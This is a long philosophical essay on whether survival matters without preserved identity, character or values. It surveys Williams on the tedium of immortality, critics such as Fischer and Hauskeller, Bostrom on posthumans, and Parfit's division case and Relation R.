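# Whether survival is worth having without one's identity or values, and what a future of endless self-improvement would be worth

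## What it means to survive and for survival to be worth having

Ethics and the philosophy of personal identity both examine what reasons a person, or a whole people, might have to want to go on existing, and whether those reasons still hold if that person or people changes a great deal. The twentieth-century English philosophers Bernard Williams and Derek Parfit approached these questions through imagined cases of very long lives and strange substitutes for ordinary survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have since raised them about technologies that might let people redesign their own minds, and about competition that might force them to. Such a future could hold descendants who share almost nothing with anyone now alive. It could also hold beings who must keep improving themselves to stay competitive and never find time to enjoy the improvement.

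Bare survival is the continued existence of a person, a people or a line of descendants, whatever their character, values or quality of life. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that it can fall short of what people want when they want to survive, but there is disagreement about what has to be added.

### What might survive

A person, humanity, and intelligent life of some kind can each survive without the others. Everyone who was alive in 1800 is dead, but humanity has survived. If one hermit outlived the rest of the species by a thousand years, a person would have survived, but humanity, in the sense most people care about, would not. Intelligent life might outlast both if another intelligent species evolved or if machines that people had built continued after them. A successor is any being that takes humanity's place, whether or not it descends biologically from humans.

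Urbanomic's *Beyond Survival*, a chapter on how people frame such problems, places nations, cultures, corporations and families between the individual and the species. It also lists technological self-modification among the things humanity may have to survive, alongside climate change and competition with artificial superintelligence. Self-modification need not kill anyone to be a danger, because the result may no longer be the thing that was trying to survive.

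A reason for valuing the survival of one of these may not apply to another. A woman may dread death because she wants to finish a book and see her children grow up. Humanity doesn't have plans like these, at least not in the same sense, so someone who wants it to continue needs a different reason.

### Identity, character and values

People often describe the worry as a fear of losing their identity, a word with several uses. *Personal Identity*, a textbook chapter from Broadview Press, starts with two new dimes, which are identical in the sense that they have the same qualities. In another sense, Fred, whom you have just bumped into, is identical with the person who sat next to you in third grade, because they are one person. Philosophers call this numerical identity, which means being the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed.

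In everyday speech, "identity" usually means the properties that someone takes to make them who they are, and an identity crisis is a crisis about those properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates how this differs from numerical identity with an imaginary woman named Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Her friends may wonder whether she is still the same person, meaning what sort of person she has become. That question makes sense only if Baffles still exists, and whether she does is the question of numerical identity.

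Character, then, is the fairly stable set of desires, concerns and traits that makes someone the sort of person they are. Values are what a person holds to be good or important and would stand by on reflection. The boundary between the two is blurred, because what people care about is part of what they are like. Even so, numerical identity, character and values come apart in ordinary life:

- An adult points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me." She is numerically identical with the child, and may have kept none of the child's temper, fears or ambitions.
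- A man of fifty stops eating meat because he has come to think that killing animals is wrong. One of his values has changed, and he is as stubborn, as funny and as devoted to his brothers as he was before.
- A woman founds a village school, and years later a younger teacher takes it over who cares about the same things for the same reasons. The values have passed on to a second person, who may be shy where the founder was loud.

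People tend to confuse whether someone would survive a change with whether that survival would be worth having. A neuroethics symposium on Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* discussed evidence that people consider the direction of a change as well as its size when they decide whether someone is still the same person. They may say that someone is, even after a very large change in personality, if they think it made the person better. Someone who says of a transformed descendant "that would still be us" may therefore be expressing a good deal of approval as well as any claim about identity.

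Philosophers have long disagreed about what numerical identity consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century hold that a future being is you if it inherits your mental features, such as your memories, beliefs and preferences, in the right way. Others hold that it must have your body or be the same living organism. A third group thinks there is no informative condition for a future being to be you. The distinctions in the list above do not depend on which view is right, and they have rough counterparts for humanity as a whole. For example, a population could descend from ours without a break for a million years and end up with neither our character nor our values.

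### Posthumans and emulations

The posthuman is one of two kinds of imagined being that recur throughout the literature. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

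One such capacity is enough to make someone posthuman on this definition. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed vigorous for three centuries would qualify, even if she looked no different from her neighbours. Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, did not qualify because, as Bostrom notes, she lost much of her vigour well before she died. Bostrom also imagines a more advanced posthuman who feels stronger than ever on their 170th birthday, has invented new art forms, and talks with friends in a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts that unaltered humans could not have.

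The definition leaves open whether such a life is good. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good but grants that others could be wretched, as some human lives are. It is hard to judge in advance. The essay *Transhumanist Values* suggests that we may be as poorly equipped to imagine the concerns of a radically enhanced human as chimpanzees are to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships.

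An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular person's brain that would think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would have to scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, model how each kind of cell handles signals, and run the model on a computer. If they succeeded, the program would seem to remember the person's childhood and answer to that person's name. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be conscious.

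Because an emulation is software, whoever controls it could copy it, pause it, or run it faster on faster hardware. Copying makes the distinction between identity and character hard to ignore. If two copies of one woman run side by side, both have her character and values on their first day, but it is difficult to see how two copies could both be numerically identical with her. An emulation also need not be a posthuman. A faithful copy of an ordinary brain, running at ordinary speed, has an ordinary mind, at least until somebody alters it or it has run for a few hundred years.

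### Three senses of "worth having"

When someone calls a future worth having, they may mean that it would be good for those who live in it. Philosophers call this kind of value well-being. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts theories of well-being into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, what is best for a person is what would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. A life is worth living if it contains more good than bad for the one who lives it, so a life can be worth living and still be much worse than it might have been. Well-being is distinct from moral status. As Bostrom points out, one person's life can go far better than another's even though both have the same moral status.

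Alternatively, the speaker may mean that the future is worth wanting by the standard of the aims, attachments and commitments of people alive today. A future may delight its inhabitants and still give us no particular reason to hope for it on our own account.

The speaker may also mean that the future would be good for the world, or simply good, without being good for anyone in particular. Often this distinction makes little practical difference. In *What Is Goodness Good For?*, Piller includes a warm blanket on a cold evening, a family and world peace among the things he would call good, and says that his list of what is good for himself and others would be pretty much the same. But the two lists can differ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain named John, whose good health is certainly good for him, though an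 onlooker might well think it bad that he is healthy.

Bostrom gives an example of a future that is good in one sense and bad in another. Joe Bloggs is an ordinary man with a life worth living. He believes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life, and by his own standards he is right. Suppose a process could gradually turn Bloggs into someone just like Haydn. The resulting life would be very good for the man who lived it, and the world would presumably gain some fine music. But Bloggs would lose his memories, goals, skills and whole personality, and he might well cease to exist. He is also devoted to Mrs Bloggs, and could hardly keep his promises to her after becoming like Haydn. He can therefore have good reason to refuse the process even if he admires the result.

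Bostrom does not think becoming posthuman must be like this, since a person could keep her memories and goals while her abilities grew. He uses the case to show that someone might accept that it could be good to be a posthuman but reject the claim that it could be good for us to become posthuman. He also allows that some pairs of lives may be too different for anyone to say which is better, and assumes only that some pairs can be compared.

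### Final and instrumental value

People pursue many things for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a series of questions. Asked why it is good to help others in need, you might reply that it is good for their needs to be satisfied. Asked why that is good, you might say that it brings them pleasure. Eventually you reach something that you can only say just is good. That thing has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. The steps leading to it have instrumental value, which means they are valuable as means, and they add no value of their own to the total. If a shorter route led to the same end, skipping the other steps would lose nothing of value.

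Many writers use "intrinsic value" for the same idea. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate the two terms. They call a thing's value intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's internal properties, and they argue that some things are valuable for their own sake because of their relations to other things. One of their examples is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer might value it without thinking it useful, and an exact replica would not be an adequate substitute. Someone could similarly care about humanity for its own sake, partly because of its history and its ties to us. They would then not regard an equally clever and happy replacement as just as good.

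The distinction matters for endless self-improvement. A man might learn a skill to get a better job, take the job to pay for more training, and train to get a better job again. If nothing in this cycle is worth having for its own sake, the whole cycle is worth nothing, however quickly he repeats it. People who admire a life of constant improvement usually reply that growth or achievement has final value. Lists of final goods do not settle the disagreement. One of the longest, which the encyclopedia takes from the American philosopher William Frankena, includes achievement, power, adventure and novelty, but also peace, contentment and friendship.

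### Chosen and forced self-improvement

Self-improvement means deliberately increasing one's own abilities, through effort or technology. People may choose it because they want an ability or enjoy acquiring it. Competition may also force it on them, when people who stay the same lose their income, standing or place in the world to people who improve.

The same improvement can be chosen freely or taken under pressure. *What is Transhumanism?* describes future drugs and gene therapies that would change personality, for instance by helping people overcome shyness or become more creative. A shy man might choose such a drug because he would like to talk to his neighbours. But if every employer in his trade hires only people who have taken it, he may feel pressured to take it even if he likes himself better as he is.

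A thought experiment of Bostrom's helps to tell the motives apart. He imagines people confined alone for the rest of their lives with books, instruments and paints, and with no audience to pay or praise them. He conjectures that the most gifted would still work hard at their gifts, for what the abilities themselves bring. The case isolates the part of an improvement's worth that has nothing to do with rivals. The rest may be positional, meaning that its worth to its owner depends on having more of it than others have. First place in a race is a positional good. If all the runners train twice as hard, they all become fitter, but there is still only one first place.

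A person can freely choose something without valuing it for its own sake. Someone who learns to drive so that she can visit her mother chooses the skill freely, but as a means. In mixed cases, a person takes up a discipline under pressure and comes to love it.

### The main views

Williams held that a person has reason to want a future only if it will clearly be she who lives it and if that life is suitably related to her present aims. For Parfit, what matters in survival is psychological connection with some later person, which can exist even without identity. Others apply a similar condition to the species, holding that humanity's survival is not enough if its values are lost. Hanson and some others reply that our successors may hold values of their own, much as we have departed from our ancestors' values. The view that endless self-improvement is a good life is associated with transhumanism,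 which More counts among the "philosophies of life" in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. Critics of this view answer that a good life needs rest and play, and that a future without them would be poor however capable its inhabitants became.

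## The view that survival must serve a person's present aims

In "The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality" (1973), Williams argues that death is usually an evil for the person who dies, but that nobody has reason to want to live for ever. These conclusions seem to conflict, but both depend on his account of what gives people a reason to go on living. That account also applies to much shorter lives, because it implies that a future self can be too unlike me for my present aims to give me any reason to want to become that person.

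### Why death is an evil

Epicurus and his Roman follower Lucretius taught that death is nothing to us, since once it comes we are no longer there to suffer from it. Williams replies that if a woman wants something, she has reason to prefer getting it, and so has reason to avoid whatever would stop her, including death. Death can therefore be a misfortune for her even if it is painless and she is no longer there to feel the loss.

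Some desires give people no reason to stay alive, because people have them only on the assumption that they will be alive. Williams calls these desires conditional. A man who expects to be alive next month wants his tooth filled, but he doesn't stay alive in order to have it filled. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, point out that someone may want pain medication for as long as she lives and also want her life to end.

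Williams identifies the other kind of desire by imagining someone who considers suicide because he foresees some great evil, but decides to go on living. Some desire must have moved him, and it can't have been conditional on his being alive, because he was deciding whether to stay alive. Williams calls such a desire categorical. Typical examples are wanting to finish a book, to see one's children grow up or to win some fight for justice. Most people never ask themselves whether to go on living, and Williams thinks this is because they have categorical desires. Whether a desire is categorical depends on the part it plays in someone's life. Mitchell-Yellin notes in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that one person may live in order to finish a book, while another wants to finish it only because she will be around anyway.

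Williams accepts that people have a drive towards self-preservation, but he thinks that a person who seriously asks whether to go on living can't answer just by saying that she wants to. Her desire to live needs support from a desire for something else, so survival alone gives her no reason to continue. On this view, she doesn't need pleasure either, because a strong enough purpose gives a person reason to live through years of misery.

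Williams adds that the "something else" may be as little as the desire to acquire new desires and satisfy them. This concession creates a problem for his later argument, because someone with that desire could welcome a future in which she wants quite different things.

### Elina Makropulos

The woman in the title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Her father, court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. In the play she is 342 years old and, by Williams's account, has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies. A young woman then destroys the formula, despite the protests of some older men.

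Elina is healthy, and Williams keeps her body at one age so that ageing can't explain what is wrong. He thinks everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has lost her categorical desires, and with them her reason to take the elixir again.

A character in an opera can't show what would happen to everyone. She may have been easily bored, or unlucky in the people she knew. Williams therefore needs an argument that what went wrong for her would go wrong for anybody who lived long enough.

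### The two conditions and the dilemma

He begins by asking what an endless life would have to be like for someone to have reason to want it, and gives two conditions. First, it should clearly be me who lives for ever. Second, the state in which I survive should offer a life that, as I look forward to it, is "adequately related" to the aims I now have in wanting to survive at all.

The argument depends mainly on the second condition. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, points out that this condition would be strange if taken too literally, since mortal people have hardly any desires that would take infinite time to satisfy. He suggests a more charitable reading, on which categorical desires must keep giving me reason to continue the endless life, and must connect in some foreseeable way with the desires I have now. If they didn't, I would have no more reason to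 care about my future self's projects than about my neighbour's.

The dilemma is that over an endless life, a person's character will either stay much the same or change. What people can care about depends on their character, so if hers stays the same, only a limited range of things can interest her, and she will eventually exhaust them and end up like Elina. If her character changes enough for new things to keep interesting her, the person she becomes will eventually have aims unrelated to her present ones. That life may be full of interest, but it doesn't meet the second condition, and she has no reason now to want it.

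Interpreters disagree about whether such a change would also break the first condition. Mitchell-Yellin takes Williams to hold that a present and a future person are identical only if they share some categorical desires. This makes it hard for Williams to describe his own heroine, Elina. If her categorical desires have all gone, she is no longer the woman who first drank the elixir, and that woman never became bored. If she still has them but they no longer move her, then having a categorical desire isn't enough to give someone a reason to live. Altshuler thinks Williams had a much broader view of identity, on which a person can survive a great change of character. Altshuler's reading fits the story better, because the bored woman is plainly Elina, who has lost her reason to continue.

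### Serial lives and Teiresias

Someone might hope to escape boredom by living an endless series of lives, each with its own character and no memory of the others. The series could still fail the second condition, even if one body lasts through all the lives and that is enough for numerical identity. Suppose a botanist learns that after her present life she will begin again as a soldier who knows nothing about her and has no interest in plants. She may wish the soldier well, but his life would do nothing for the work she hopes to finish or the people she loves. It would therefore not give her the kind of reason to go on that she has for wanting another year of her present life.

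Williams also rejects a model in which memory links a series of very different lives. He imagines Teiresias, the seer of Greek myth who lived as both a man and a woman, going through a long series of such lives and remembering them all. Teiresias, he says, would have no character of his own, either during the series or as a result of it, and would have become more a phenomenon than a person.

Williams's claim that Teiresias isn't a person is one of the weaker parts of the essay. A man who could remember fifty lives might compare them, regret some and develop tastes and loyalties that none of the fifty contained. He would then have an unusually rich character. Williams can still reply that the man at the start of the series can't foresee that character or have aims that depend on it, but that objection concerns the link to present aims and wouldn't show that Teiresias isn't a person. Later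 writers count memory among the links that make up psychological connectedness, and some give it much more weight than Williams does.

### Why a cure for boredom would not be enough

Williams thinks a drug that prevented boredom would not fix what spoils an endless life, because he takes Elina's boredom to be something like a perception that little in her surroundings still means anything to her. The drug would hide this from her without changing it. *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something* interprets "bored" in Williams's sense as alienated from one's environment and existence, and someone could be alienated in this way while feeling quite cheerful.

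Williams also considers whether an immortal could prevent boredom by spending eternity in some absorbing activity, such as intellectual inquiry. He doubts that anything could absorb a person of definite character at every moment for ever. If she did lose herself in it completely, he thinks it would be doubtful whether she was still the one living the life.

Williams is right that feeling content doesn't settle whether a life is worth continuing. But if boredom is like a perception, it can be mistaken. A depressed man may find nothing worth doing in a city full of things he would normally love, and a drug that lifted his mood would help him see his situation more accurately. So an immortal's boredom doesn't prove that she has nothing left to live for. Williams needs separate grounds for thinking that her world would run out of things she could care about, and his critics have mostly focused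 on this claim.

### Pleasures and projects that renew themselves

The best-known reply challenges the claim that a person with a fixed character must eventually exhaust what life offers her. John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, first made it in 1994 by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A person has no wish to repeat a self-exhausting pleasure, such as doing something once just to show that she can. Good food, music, sex and meditation are repeatable, and people return to them for decades without tiring, provided they leave some time in between. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, an earlier defender of this view, who said he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

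Lamont's example shows that repetition need not be tedious, but it doesn't show that repeatable pleasures give people a reason to live. Thirst is a clear case of a conditional desire, and nobody wants to go on living just to drink another glass of water. Fischer's claim is more plausible for music or love, which some people do live for. But Altshuler warns that even a categorical desire can become conditional. Someone may long for a second date, and after enough years of dating treat the next one as a way to fill a Saturday night. She may still enjoy dating, but it no longer gives her a reason to stay alive.

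The reply is stronger when applied to projects, because new ones can keep arising. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin argue that people who expect an immortal to run out of projects seem to picture life as a library with a large but fixed number of books. New diseases appear while researchers are curing the old ones, and people would write many more novels while an immortal was reading all the interesting ones on her list. Chappell, another critic of Williams, counts friendship and bringing up children among the projects that could give an endless life its point, and there would presumably always be more people to befriend.

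A defender of Williams can grant all this and say that the limit is in the person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has done mathematics for a million years and meets a new kind of problem. She may well think "so what?" Altshuler likewise suggests that, over a long enough time, many of our experiences reduce to patterns and look like more of the same. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this treats everything we value as if it were information. It would be bizarre to say that, having had many friends, one had got everything there was to get out of friendship.

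The critics have the better of the argument against Williams's strongest claim, that everyone would eventually get bored. To defend it, he must rule out even one lasting exception. Elina's three centuries are weak evidence for that, particularly when some people we know seem to find nearly everything interesting. The critics can't prove that such a person would still be interested after a million years, but they don't need to. Burley (2009) concludes in *Immortality and Meaning* that neither Williams nor Chappell has firm grounds. That is fair for any prediction about how such a life would go, but it is worse for Williams because his argument depends on boredom being inevitable.

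The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has stressed that a person who could enlarge her own mind would have still more to discover. But if she escapes boredom by changing what she can understand and enjoy, her character may change a good deal too, and she would then face the other side of Williams's dilemma.

### Desires that change while character lasts

Williams makes it sound as though a person must either keep her character and run out of aims, or find new aims and lose her character. Another reply is that her categorical desires can change one after another while much of her character remains. A woman may live for surgery at thirty, for her children at forty-five and for restoring a neglected garden at seventy, and still be recognisably as thorough and impatient as she ever was. Most people would agree that at thirty she had reason to want to reach seventy. Williams's critics ask why such ordinary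 change should count against living just because the life is longer. Gorman notes that people often accuse Williams of applying a stricter test to immortal lives than to mortal ones.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) includes a more extreme case. Toddlers surely have good reason to live well into adulthood, even though as adults they will want things they would never consider pursuing now. If so, we may have reason to want to become immortals whose aims we can't yet imagine.

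The toddler example shows that a future can be good for someone without serving any aim she has now. But Williams is asking whether a person has reason, from her present point of view, to want a future. A toddler is a special case here because she has almost no settled aims to lose, while an adult such as Joe Bloggs, the devoted husband in Bostrom's example, has many. The case for growing up therefore doesn't apply straightforwardly to people who already have settled aims to abandon.

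Altshuler offers another defence, since he thinks the two sides are considering survival from different points in time. A person looking back over her life sees how each change led to the next and is usually confident that she has survived them all, but a person looking forward may be dismayed by what she will become. Suppose a young campaigner expects to be a complacent landowner in middle age. She is not comforted by knowing that the landowner will be content and will remember her campaigning as foolish. Knowing that the change will be slow may not help either, since she can then expect a long erosion of everything she cares about. Altshuler argues that the forward view suits Williams's question better. From the backward view, it is always too early to say whether immortality is desirable, because there is always more life to come.

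He is right that the question concerns what someone has reason to want now, but this defence saves only part of the original argument. A woman whose desires keep renewing could live for ten thousand years and have good reason every day to want the next. Williams accepts that anyone with categorical desires has reason not to die yet. He can still say that her present aims don't extend to the end of those ten thousand years, but not that her life must at some point become unliveable or that she would be making a mistake by going on with it. It is a separate question whether a long series of small changes, each of which she approves, would preserve what matters to her.

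Williams's own concession weakens even the claim about present aims. If a woman wants to go on having new desires and satisfying them, a remote future with unfamiliar desires may be what she wants. Many people seem to feel something like this when they say they would like to see what happens next. Williams could reply that the wish has too little content to relate her "adequately" to such a distant life, but he doesn't say how much relation is adequate.

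Mitchell-Yellin thinks the account would work better if it were about values instead of desires. As he describes it, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, respond to it emotionally, see reasons in it and act to protect or promote it. He cites studies, including one in which people imagined meeting an acquaintance again after forty years, where judgments about whether someone was still the same person depended more on moral traits, such as values, than on any other psychological or bodily feature. If values are what must last, a person's projects could change many times and she could still have hope for what she cares about. The main danger would then be changes in the world. For example, a woman who loved forests could outlive the last of them without ever having tired of walking in one.

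### Very long lives and endless ones

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler says Williams's story illustrates that people need categorical desires and that someone might outlive hers. He points out that the story isn't really about immortality, since Elina lives for 342 years and would have died rather young if human beings normally lived for a thousand. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a discussion of Williams's essay that similarly distinguishes an existence that can't end from one that lasts a thousand or a million years.

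This criticism succeeds. It widens Williams's argument, which now applies to any life long enough to use up a person's interests, whether or not that life would ever have ended. But he can no longer rely on infinite time, in which even a very slow process of exhaustion reaches its end. If the life is only very long, whether the argument applies depends on how quickly a given person's interests wear out, and we know very little about that.

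The difference also affects what kind of immortality anyone could hope for. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish true immortality, in which nothing can kill a person, from medical immortality, in which a person can't die of disease or ageing but can still die in an accident. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that a medically immortal person would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. Elina wasn't even medically immortal, since she needed a new dose every three hundred years.

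Some philosophers fear that an immortal would put everything off because there would always be time. Williams's worry is different, since Elina has nothing left that she wants to do and so nothing to postpone. Someone who might die tomorrow by falling down a well also can't count on there always being time. Even someone who could never die would have to visit the pyramids before they crumbled, and would have only one chance to see her baby's first steps.

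Scheffler's own argument does concern endlessness. He thinks that much of what we value depends on life having stages and on our being open to danger and loss, so a life without death wouldn't be recognisably human. He may well be right, but a person unhappy enough with the human condition might still want such a life.

### Dying too late

Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams while granting his critics' main point, that it is far from certain we would run out of things to live for. On his reading, Williams needs only two weaker claims, that we could conceivably run out and that if we did, we would have died too late. People readily accept that someone can die too early, while she still has much to live for, but Hauskeller thinks Williams's critics have largely ignored the opposite misfortune of dying too late.

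The replies about renewable pleasures and projects don't refute this version, because they show at most that an immortal needn't become like Elina. But it establishes much less than Williams set out to prove. The chance that something bad might happen late in a long life is a weak reason to refuse that life. It can happen in an ordinary life too, and nobody concludes that a man who loses all interest in living at sixty should have hoped to die at fifty.

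Gorman reaches a conclusion between Hauskeller's and Williams's. Some people with unusual psychological features may be able to enjoy an immortal life, but none of us has good reason to bet on being one of them. How bad the bet is depends on whether one can end the life. Elina could stop taking the elixir, so the bleak final stretch of her life was limited, and she could weigh it against whatever was good in the centuries before. If she could never have died, that stretch would have had no end, and even a small chance of it might have been enough to make her refuse the first dose. Someone as indifferent as Elina, however, might not care enough to end her life even when she could. Still, for the kind of long life that medicine might one day provide, Gorman's warning seems to favour keeping the ability to end it over refusing to begin.

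Hauskeller's defence also applies only to people who run out of things to live for. A woman who has changed beyond recognition over ten thousand years, and is delighted with her life, hasn't lived too long by her own standards. If anything is wrong with her survival, it is that her life now contains nothing that the person who first took the elixir hoped to live for.

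## The view that identity is not what matters

Williams held that a future is worth my wanting only if I will clearly be the one living it and it connects with my present aims. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects the first requirement. He argues that people who hope to survive have reason to want some later person to have the right psychological links to them, and that it matters little, if at all, whether that person is numerically identical with them. If he is right, someone thinking about a posthuman future can ask how much of her psychology would survive in it without first settling whether she would still exist.

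### The division case

The argument uses an operation that the philosopher David Wiggins had imagined earlier. An accident has fatally injured a man and destroyed the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons divide the man's brain and put one half in each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each has the man's character and seems to remember living his life. Parfit assumes that the two halves are exactly alike, which is not true of real brains. The surgery does have a partial precedent, because surgeons treating epilepsy have cut the bridge between the two halves of patients' brains. Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, remarks that it is hard to give a plausible answer to how many people such a patient's body then contains.

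Half a brain seems to be enough for survival. Most people agree that a man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a new body. People have also survived a stroke or injury that disabled one half of the brain, though some had to relearn skills such as adult speech. So the man would presumably survive if surgeons moved one half of his brain and destroyed the other. The puzzle arises when surgeons move each half into a different body and both transplants work.

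In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, Parfit considers the possible answers. One is that the man did not survive, but he would have survived if just one transplant had worked, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. Another is that he is one of the two people who woke up, but they are exactly alike, and nothing seems to make him one rather than the other. He can hardly be both, because they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. They are therefore two people, and one person can't be identical with two.

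One might still say that the man is now a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't think this absurd. He imagines disconnecting the halves of his brain during a maths exam, working on a different calculation with each, and reuniting them to write up the better result. It seems right to say that one person did both calculations. But the halves of his mind soon rejoin, unlike the two people in the division case. Another suggestion is that those two people together make up a third, the original man. This implies that if the two fought a duel, three people would be fighting, with the original man on both sides.

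The least strained answer is that the man is neither of the two survivors, though this needn't be as bad for him as death. He is related to each of them just as he would have been to a single survivor, and that would have counted as ordinary survival. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to a man who thinks that taking a drug that could double his years of life would kill him. The difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time. The man who divides may have other reasons to dislike the result, since two people will want his job and his house, but these are not reasons to think that he has died.

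In a later reply to a critic, Parfit (1993) argues that identity is a one-to-one relation, whereas what matters in survival can hold between one person and two, as the division case shows. He concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. He adds that the argument doesn't assume that psychological links are what matters, and that he had not yet mentioned them when he first gave it.

### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

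Parfit's account of what does matter begins with direct psychological connections. One holds when a person remembers an experience that she had earlier, or carries out an intention that she formed earlier. Another holds when she goes on having the same belief, desire or trait. He then defines three relations:

- **Psychological connectedness** is the holding of particular direct connections. It comes in degrees. Between a person today and a person yesterday there might be several thousand connections, or only one.
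- **Strong connectedness** holds when there are enough direct connections. Parfit says that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
- **Psychological continuity** is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Continuity can hold where strong connectedness doesn't. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to herself at twenty, but each day of her life has been strongly connected to the day before, so the chain is unbroken. Like continuity, identity is transitive, so if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. People who explain identity psychologically therefore appeal to continuity. They add that the chain must have the right kind of cause and must not branch, as it does in the division case.

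Relation R is psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause. Parfit claims that this relation is what fundamentally matters, whether or not it branches. He also claims that any cause will do, and compares this to a blind man receiving artificial eyes that give him exactly the visual experiences natural eyes would. What the man has is just as good as seeing, even if the abnormal cause means that he doesn't really see.

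Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected that memory can't help to explain identity because people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit replies with the story of Jane, who agrees to have surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She then seems to remember lightning striking a church tower and a tugboat in Venice, a city she has never visited. Paul did see this, so she has what Parfit calls a quasi-memory, which is like a memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. Parfit can therefore use quasi-memories to define Relation R without presupposing identity.

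A more serious weakness is that the threshold for strong connectedness depends on counting connections, and it isn't clear how to count them. Remembering breakfast and being devoted to a daughter for life may each count as one connection, but hardly anyone would think them equally important to survival. Parfit admits that no precise definition of "enough" is plausible. This vagueness matters little in ordinary life, where people have many connections, but it would matter to someone deciding which parts of her mind to alter.

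Relation R is also harder to accept as a substitute for survival when the original person is still alive. Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. It normally destroys the traveller's body, but a new model leaves him alive with a damaged heart and a few days to live. His replica will live for another forty years, bring up his children and finish his book. Parfit says that having this replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in the traveller's position would surely disagree, with some reason, since the replica continues his life only as it was up to the scan. But the replica lacks only his last few days, and a man who woke up having forgotten the past few days wouldn't conclude that he had died.

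### Why concern for the distant future may fade

Parfit describes how connectedness weakens over an ordinary life as memories fade, people fulfil their ambitions and form new ones, and traits gradually change. He illustrates this with imaginary beings who are like us except that they reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate offshoots as a person today is to herself tomorrow. After enough divisions, a remote descendant may have no direct connections to the first being. A chain of continuity still joins them, but Parfit thinks the first being is as distant from that descendant as he is from his own great-great-grandson.

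He suggests that connectedness is the more important part of what matters. If so, a woman may reasonably care less about herself in fifty years than about herself next week, because fewer of her memories, aims and traits are likely to last that long. If she could keep nearly all of them, she would have nearly as much reason to care about that later self as about next week's.

It isn't clear whether Parfit means only that such fading concern is reasonable, or also that it would be a mistake to care more. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because Relation R includes continuity as well as connectedness, and a woman who cares equally about every part of her future can say that she values the whole chain of connections. Even if she cares less about herself at ninety, she still has the reasons anyone has not to leave an old woman cold and poor.

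### Is identity a further fact?

Parfit calls his view Reductionist because it holds that a person's continued existence just consists in physical and psychological facts, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Many people will feel that this account leaves something out. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, the question has no answer, and someone who knows what happened isn't missing any fact. Parfit thinks the question "Will that person be me?" can also have no answer, even for someone who knows all the physical and psychological facts.

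Non-Reductionists, such as Butler and the contemporary philosopher Richard Swinburne, hold that identity is a further fact. On the best-known version, each person is or has an indivisible soul. The view rests on a powerful intuition. If a man knows that someone will wake in agony after an operation, it seems that this person must either be him or not be him, since nobody could be partly him while feeling all of the pain. Parfit admits that it is very hard to believe that there might be no answer to whether the person will be him.

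Parfit's main argument against the further fact is a range of imaginary operations. In the first, surgeons change nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo, and he wakes up with a slight taste for acting. Each later operation replaces a few more cells, until in the last one surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo at thirty. He plainly survives the first operation but not the last. If the question of whether he survives must always have an answer, then somewhere in the range a few cells and one small change of character determine it, though nobody could discover where. Parfit finds this harder to believe than that the question has no answer in the middle cases.

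He also considers what evidence could support the existence of a soul that carried a person's psychology. Surgeons might replace more and more of someone's brain with dissimilar cells and find that he stayed entirely himself up to some critical point, then changed completely. We have good reason to expect a gradual change, because memory and character depend so closely on the brain. This counts strongly against a soul that carries our psychology, but much less against a further fact about identity that has no effect on anyone's thoughts or behaviour. Parfit conceded in 1971 that he couldn't see how to disprove the belief that questions about identity must always have an answer, and could only make it seem implausible.

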